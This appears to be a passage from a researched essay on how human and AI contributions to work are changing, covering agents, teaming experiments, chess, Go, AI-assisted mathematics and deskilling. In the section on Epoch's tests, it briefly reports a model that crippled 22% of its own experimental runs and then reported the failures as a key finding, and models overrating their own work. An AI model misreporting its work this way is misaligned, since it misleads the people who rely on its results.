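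Developers disagree about how much human review code needs. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains, and another that wants people accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code at all. Others argue that people should review only selected concerns. Many of the developers surveyed use AI for part of the review, to write comments, explain a change or decide which changes deserve attention, which is a form of deferral.

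The best-known evidence that AI slows programmers down, a 2025 METR trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, is now out of date. METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both margins of error included no change. METR thought both figures understated the benefit, because many developers would no longer take part, or submit certain tasks, if they might have to work without AI. Even a clear gain on single tasks would be weak evidence of a similar gain in releases, since much of the gain in commits did not lead to more releases.

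### Waiting for a person

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's study of its own staff. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were logging six hours for every hour employees worked, and output per person had risen in engineering, sales and contract processing. The researchers call human attention the bottleneck. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week just to read everything their agents wrote.

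Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions in which employees managed agents, instead of using them to do a task, rose from 10% to 22%. Engineers made five times as many commits as six months earlier, but deciding and coordinating had not become any faster. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. This was partly because the company had grown, but technical staff who manage nobody also spent 16% more.

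Waiting time is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it sounds. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs almost nothing if the company pays only for what it produces, while an idle engineer is expensive. A sensible firm would let agents wait for people, as a hospital keeps spare instruments so that its surgeons never have to wait. The waiting would matter if the agents' next hour of work were valuable, but commits don't show whether it is.

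### AI in place of a colleague

Much human work is done with other people, and AI may lower the value of a colleague. Lakhani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Cybernetic Teammate* with a preregistered field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The paper's first version, published in 2025, reports that 776 professionals worked on real product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a generative AI tool. Each pair had one specialist from research and development and one from the commercial side.

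Expert judges rated the proposals, and the results are in standard deviations above the average for a person working alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. A colleague added 0.24 without AI but only 0.02 with it, so on this measure AI was nearly a complete substitute for the second person. A pair also uses twice as many working hours as one person.

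AI also replaced some of the colleague's expertise. Without AI, the research specialists leaned towards technical ideas and the commercial specialists towards commercial ones, but the two groups' proposals looked much alike when they used it. People who used AI reported more enthusiasm and less frustration, benefits people often get from a good teammate.

Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce proposals that ranked in the best tenth. For new products, one excellent idea can be worth more than many decent ones, so the average understates what the second person added. The experiment covered about a day's work on early ideas, so it could not measure what colleagues do for each other over months, such as catching a bad assumption, sharing news or teaching a beginner. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, engineers said they now took questions to Claude first that they used to take to colleagues,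 and one missed having junior people come and ask. The experiment had no proposals written by AI alone, so it shows human augmentation but cannot show synergy.

### More output and fewer new hires

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 of Anthropic's business customers. Few of the companies described layoffs, but many had reduced hiring, and they said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it.

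In *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, Faisal (2026) reports that interviewees mostly described AI as a way to produce more and less often as a way to cut costs. Some companies gave one employee a whole workflow that several people used to share. Others moved staff to bottlenecks such as code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*, quotes a description of this as moving jobs toward "the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish". The next model may be able to do the tasks these people moved to.

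Counting layoffs misses much of the effect on employment. If a firm's output grows by 50% and output per person doubles, it needs a quarter fewer people. It can shrink that much without layoffs if enough people leave and it replaces few of them. Many of the companies had also cut back on contractors, particularly offshore ones, who would not appear in a count of domestic layoffs.

Cheaper machine work seems to hurt beginners more than established staff. At Anthropic itself, junior people fell from 27% of technical hires to 9% between early 2025 and 2026, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%. Hiring managers there now give more weight to autonomy and judgement and less to technical expertise. This fits the prediction that AI raises the value of spotting what is worth doing and lowers the value of skill in carrying it out. It also fits Ide and Talamàs's hierarchy, where autonomous agents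 compete with the people at the bottom, who handle routine problems.

These findings can't be taken as an estimate for the whole economy. Anthropic sells Claude, and it chose companies already paying for it. The sample leaves out firms that tried AI and gave up, as well as competitors that lost business to the firms that expanded. The researchers selected companies for variety and don't claim they are typical. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the staff study and its framing, with a stock market listing expected within weeks. A fast-growing company can also have other reasons to prefer experienced engineers. The finding of reduced hiring deserves somewhat more trust than the finding that AI is valuable, because a company selling AI has little to gain from telling the public that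 its customers hire fewer people.

### The Turing Trap

If AI can either raise the value of human work or replace it, developers and governments have some choice about which kind to build. Brynjolfsson argues that they are choosing badly. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to test whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, and Brynjolfsson thinks imitating people has been the field's goal ever since. He calls it automation when machines copy what people already do, and augmentation when machines let people do new things. In his view, automation makes machines substitutes for workers, who lose bargaining power, and with it their political influence, to whoever owns the machines, while augmentation leaves people indispensable, so they can insist on a share of the gains.

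Brynjolfsson also argues that automating existing work adds less to total output than making new things possible. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to making pots. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free pots, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most economic value since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Median wages are more than ten times what they were in 1820, because tools such as the bulldozer made an hour of work more valuable.

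In this account, firms and researchers still prefer automation for reasons that have little to do with its value. Researchers like to copy a human ability because they know the task is possible. Managers can put a machine into an existing process without redesigning the process, and can easily measure the saving. Neither group bears the harm to displaced workers' families and towns. Governments add to the bias when they tax wages more heavily than capital.

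Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that the distinction between the two kinds of AI breaks down once there is more than one worker. Automating one person's scarce skill can open a well-paid job to many others. Satellite navigation copied what experienced taxi drivers knew, and millions of people could then drive for a living. A program that diagnosed as well as a doctor might let nurses treat many more patients. On this view, developers who aim to replace an expert may do more for ordinary workers than those who build better tools for experts. Autor and Thompson's results partly support this, since removing expert tasks brought more people into an occupation but also lowered its pay.

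The Daedalus example shows that replacing people yields less output only if the machines cannot invent. Daedalus's machines could make pots but could not invent new goods, so the Greeks stayed poor. AI that automates research would also produce the new goods. Ide and Talamàs find higher output when AI can work without people. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), automation driven by data leads to explosive growth while wages stagnate in the long run. Experiments on single tasks point the same way. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone wherever the AI was the stronger member.

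The Turing Trap's argument about bargaining power still stands, because it does not depend on augmentation producing more than automation. Suppose an economy that needs its workers produces 100 and pays them 60, while one that replaces most of them produces 300 and pays workers 30. A 15% tax on the owners' 270 would give the workers about 40 more, leaving them with 70 and the owners with 230, so both groups would be better off. Brynjolfsson accepts that such a transfer is possible, but objects that workers whom nobody needs would have little power to obtain it or to stop the owners from withdrawing it later.

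## How the human contribution changes as people and machines learn

Most economic models of automation hold people's skills fixed while the machines improve. In practice, people learn from the machines they work with and lose skills they stop using. Chess has the longest record of how this changes the human share of a joint task. Players have worked with engines (chess-playing programs) since the 1990s, and every game has a result.

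### How long people improved on chess engines

In June 2005, the supercomputer Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the ten strongest players in the world, by 5½ points to ½. Under the Elo system that chess uses for ratings, a player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points a game. Hydra's 92% corresponds to a lead of about 400 points, although six games give only a rough estimate. Yet the two amateurs who won that year's Playchess freestyle tournament, who would have lost almost every game to Hydra without their computers, did better with them than any computer did alone. A large gap in strength therefore did not rule out synergy. The engines calculated better than any person, but they judged long-term plans by rules that programmers had written, and people could probably see when those rules went wrong or when two engines disagreed.

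By 2014, the advantage of adding people to chess engines was hard to detect. In a freestyle event on Infinity Chess that year, teams combining people and engines won 53 games and engines alone won 42. If both sides had been equally strong and played equally often, a split at least this uneven would have happened about 30% of the time.

Engines then acquired much of what people had been adding. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It often gave up pieces for long-term advantages, a kind of judgement engines had lacked. Freestyle events had become rare by then, so no tournament shows when people stopped improving on the engines' play.

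The gain from human corrections should shrink as the engine improves. Suppose an engine picks an inferior move once in 100 moves, and a person notices and corrects a fifth of these. That improves two moves per 1,000, so the person cancels the gain by replacing a good move with a bad one about once in 500 moves. If the engine errs once in 1,000 moves, the limit is about once in 5,000, and the person has to be ten times as careful. This is the dominance trap, in which a stronger AI leaves less room for useful corrections. The person also has a tenth as many engine mistakes to learn from.

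People still use engines in correspondence chess, where players have several days for each move and the international federation allows computer help. Strong players now draw nearly all of their games. If each game has a 5% chance of producing a winner, a player has a 44% chance of drawing all 16 games of a final, so ties for first place are likely. Players still choose the openings and decide which lines the engines should examine for longer. It is hard to tell from results whether those choices help, because nobody can do better than a draw against accurate defence.

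### Who did what in the mathematics of 2026

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, the human share of the work is changing within months. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins every point in a network, such as the cables connecting every house in a town. Khanna, Putterman and Song's *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (November 2026) gives a method that finds one in time proportional to the number of possible links, without making random choices. Whether such a method existed had been an open question for decades.

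In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the researchers' account of their work. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

Other researchers working on networks that month divided the work differently, and *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) describes how in unusual detail. The problem is to split a network's points into two groups so that the links between the groups have the smallest total weight. The only way to learn about the network is to choose a split and ask for that total. The author wanted to know how many such questions it takes to prove that a proposed split has the smallest total. Before using AI, the author had shown that for networks in which every point is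 linked to every other, the number grows no faster than roughly n^(3/2), where n is the number of points. Given this proof, GPT-6 Astra extended the limit to all networks.

The paper's other main result, a method for finding the minimum cut without random choices, began when a colleague told the author that one step of an existing algorithm also worked in this setting. The author wondered whether a new method could start from that step instead of the approach other researchers had taken, and asked the model to try. The model quickly wrote up the proof for the step and identified the remaining obstacle.

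*Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) credits the ideas behind its main theorems to discussions between the researchers and a model. In *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), models helped develop some of the proofs. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026) mentions AI only for checking, reviewing and writing.

| Paper | AI's part in the ideas and proofs | Checking |
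|---|---|---|
| Khanna, Putterman and Song | Main ideas | The researchers |
| *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* | Extended the author's proof and tried the author's idea | Lean, a proof-checking program, with Claude Opus 5.5 doing most of the translation into its language |
| *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* | Ideas developed in discussion | The researchers |
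| *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* | Helped with some proofs | Lean, for the shortest-path results |
| *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* | None mentioned | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra took part |

These are the researchers' own descriptions of five papers in one field, so they can't show how common each arrangement is. They do show that no step was done by a person in all five. In the paper on cuts, the person supplied a question, a special case and a promising direction, and the model needed all three to produce its result. That makes good steering more valuable as models improve. But minimum spanning trees were a famous open problem, so suggesting them took no special insight. If models can work through the well-known problems, a person's taste in questions will matter mainly for those that nobody has posed yet.

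Machines are also taking over checking, though someone still has to confirm that a formal proof proves the intended theorem. Simplifying and clarifying may remain human work for longer, because their purpose is to help other people understand the result.

### Where results are hard to check

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its employees' work by giving them 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement.

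Some of the failures would be hard to notice without knowing the subject. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it crammed in so much information that the chart's point was no longer clear.

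By November, newer models were available, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. They also rated their own output above better human work, so they could not have replaced the human graders.

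A model that meets 82% of a task's requirements on average can still be far from automating the task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each of them independently 82% of the time. It then meets all 20 only 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it meets them all 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. A model can therefore improve for a long time while rarely completing a task to standard, then start doing so quite suddenly.

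Compared with the mathematics papers, these results suggest that the human share of the work lasts longer where output is hard to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their group's first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

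There are two reasons to expect such a gap. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, without paying people to judge them. Automatic checking also makes an unreliable model useful. If a model proves a theorem in 2% of its attempts, 200 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing a proof, and a proof checker can test them all at almost no cost. If a person has to spend an hour checking each attempt, finding one proof takes 50 hours on average.

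The comparison exaggerates the gap, though. Researchers publish the theorems a model proved but seldom the ones it failed to prove, whereas Epoch counted every task. The gap may also close quickly. The best average on Epoch's tests rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

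It is hard to tell whether checking has been done well. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of testing whether results in social science papers can be reproduced. Teams of people with AI assistance had no measurable advantage over teams without it, and the AI-assisted teams detected fewer major errors. AI alone reproduced 37% of results, which could still be useful for papers that nobody would otherwise check.

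People may lose work that is hard to check before machines can do it well, because a buyer who can't tell a good report from a merely plausible one may accept the cheaper one. Epoch avoided this because its employees could recognise misleading charts and faulty experiments, and spent their time doing so.

### What remains when people work without the machine

Whether people can keep supplying that judgement depends on how they acquire it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether consultants could do data science with ChatGPT and whether they learned any by doing so. The trial enrolled 986 people at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom reported no coding experience. The paper reports a sample of 573, and 487 people submitted work to be scored.

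One group had 20 minutes of training in using ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 at the time, and the other had 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. Each person then did two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. The designers chose problems that ChatGPT could explain well but not solve alone, and used the performance of data scientists working without AI as the benchmark.

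The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the others on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. ChatGPT users who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics, but a large gap remained on prediction. Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better than the rest. The ChatGPT group was also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, and tended to overrate it.

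This last result is the most worrying for anyone setting up a hybrid system. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at judging what an AI knew were also better at solving problems with it, and three hours of successful work with ChatGPT seems to have made the consultants worse at judging what it knew. One possible reason is that ChatGPT could explain these tasks well, which made it seem more capable than it was.

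The trial found that ChatGPT users learned no more than people using ordinary resources, though they may still have learned something. Three hours is a short time to learn statistics. About half of those enrolled submitted no work, which could distort the comparison if different kinds of people dropped out of each group. The consultants also started with little data science knowledge, so the trial could not test whether people lose skills they already have.

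The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at several centres. Before AI assistance became routine, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. After it became routine, their detection rate without AI fell to 22.4%.

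The study was observational, and the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent on each examination, which also affects detection. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same class of AI assistance did not improve detection, so it is less obvious that doctors had come to depend on it. The result justifies a better study, but it does not measure how much skill doctors lose.

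Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the best-established example. Pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skill but become worse at staying aware of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Those are the skills they need when the automation fails. By contrast, reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that students who used calculators became better at both calculation and problem-solving.

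One explanation is that a student with a calculator still has to work out what to calculate, while a pilot on autopilot can go for hours without making a decision. Generative AI can take over the deciding as well as the calculating, so it may be closer to the autopilot. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with limited early support. They cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its work. The survey relied on self-reports, and the result may partly reflect sensible trust on tasks the AI does well.

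### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players show that people can also improve when a machine surpasses them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived in 2016. The players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these became better on average.

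Choi, Kang and colleagues studied the change more closely in 749,190 professional moves from the years around the release of an AI Go program. Players made fewer and smaller mistakes and chose the program's preferred moves more often. The improvement was largest among younger players and early in the game, when the outcome is most uncertain. Neither study has a comparison group without AI, because every professional could use such programs. But a sudden improvement in records that span decades is hard to explain otherwise.

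Copying probably explains part of this, since players can memorise the program's openings. But openings last only a few dozen moves, and professionals play tournament games without the program, so they had a strong reason to understand why a move worked. They could also review each game with the program afterwards to see which of their decisions had been mistakes. Nobody had told the consultants that their living would depend on working without ChatGPT, and they did not get a corrected version of their work to study.

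The players' improvement has not made them useful partners for the best programs in ordinary games, but people may still add something where a program has a systematic fault. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a superhuman program, with no help from a computer during play. Pelrine used a plan that another program had discovered by training specifically to beat KataGo. It involved surrounding a group of stones in a way that most human players would have noticed, but KataGo did not. Pelrine needed skill at the game to understand the plan and carry it out.

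### Learning when to trust the machine

Most experiments on human-AI teams leave little room for learning. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, which found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than their better member alone. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without finding out whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave outcome feedback by showing people the correct answer after each case. The reanalysis was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026 (idw, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, 2026).

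The table gives the average synergy, as Hedges' g, in the studies with and without feedback.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (272 effects) | 0.12 (98 effects) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (148 effects) | 0.30 (24 effects) |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. The 0.30 has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so pairs with explanations and feedback may not have achieved synergy. The difference between the two kinds of study is better supported. When the AI explained its answers, g was 0.60 higher in studies with feedback than in those without, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When the AI did not explain its answers, feedback made no clear difference.

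A lack of feedback may explain why, in some experiments, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. People who get no feedback cannot discover that some convincing explanations accompany wrong answers. Feedback can help them learn to use the explanations to judge whether an answer is right.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that provided it may differ from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues tested a dozen other characteristics one at a time, and the result kept the same direction, but 24 effects is little evidence for any conclusion. Most studies also reported only average performance over all cases, including the early ones people judged before they had learned anything, so feedback may help more than these figures suggest.

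Berger and colleagues could track learning case by case in three of the studies. Participants came to follow a better-performing AI more often only when the cases contained useful signals about whom to trust. Following a stronger AI more often raises the pair's score towards the AI's. To do better than the AI, people have to learn where it fails, and a better AI provides fewer failures to learn from. Good feedback can therefore teach people the useful lesson that they should leave the work to the machine, without producing synergy.

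### Arrangements that keep a skill and arrangements that use it up

Dellermann and colleagues' definition of hybrid intelligence requires people and AI to keep improving by learning from each other. In Go, the learning is now mostly one-way, because professionals study the programs but the strongest programs have not needed human games since AlphaGo Zero. When machines do learn from people, as when a picture-sorting system trains on its users' labels, the next human answer often becomes less valuable. Mutual learning can therefore improve both people and machines until there is no longer a reason to combine them.

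In fields where people still have to steer and check machines, the evidence suggests that they keep their skill if they form their own judgement before seeing the machine's and later find out which was right. Go professionals do both. Answering before seeing the AI's advice, as clinicians did in the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, gives them practice but often no feedback. A doctor may learn within days that a suspicious growth was harmless, but may not hear for years about a cancer that everyone missed. Clinics could make up for this by having doctors regularly judge old cases with known outcomes.

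Delegating whole tasks to a machine erodes a person's skill, because they do not practise the steps that lead to the final output. Catalini and colleagues' warning about untrained beginners applies here. A firm could easily miss the problem because the saving appears immediately and the loss appears years later.

Deferral falls in between, because people keep their judgement active on the cases the machine finds difficult, but beginners lose the easy cases they would have learned from. If an organisation sends people a random sample of easy cases to check the machine's error estimates, those cases can also serve as training. A system might also adjust its help to the person. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes one, built at Harvard and tested online on more than 1,000 people, that uses reinforcement learning to decide when and how much to help. Whether such a system preserves skill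 would depend on its reward, since rewarding it only for correct decisions today would not train it to let people struggle with a case they could learn from.

An organisation can estimate what it loses and gains when staff practise without the machine. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients with AI, in 28% without it if they stay in practice, and in 22% without it if they don't. Suppose also that doing a tenth of colonoscopies without AI is enough to stay in practice. Doing so loses 0.2 detections per 100 patients, because the detection rate is 2 percentage points lower in a tenth of examinations. It gains 6 detections per 100 patients whenever the AI is unavailable, so total detections rise if the AI is unavailable more than about 3% of the time. A clinic whose AI almost never fails would detect slightly fewer adenomas by this estimate. But the estimate leaves out errors in the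 AI's advice that a doctor in practice would have caught, which occur even when the AI is working.
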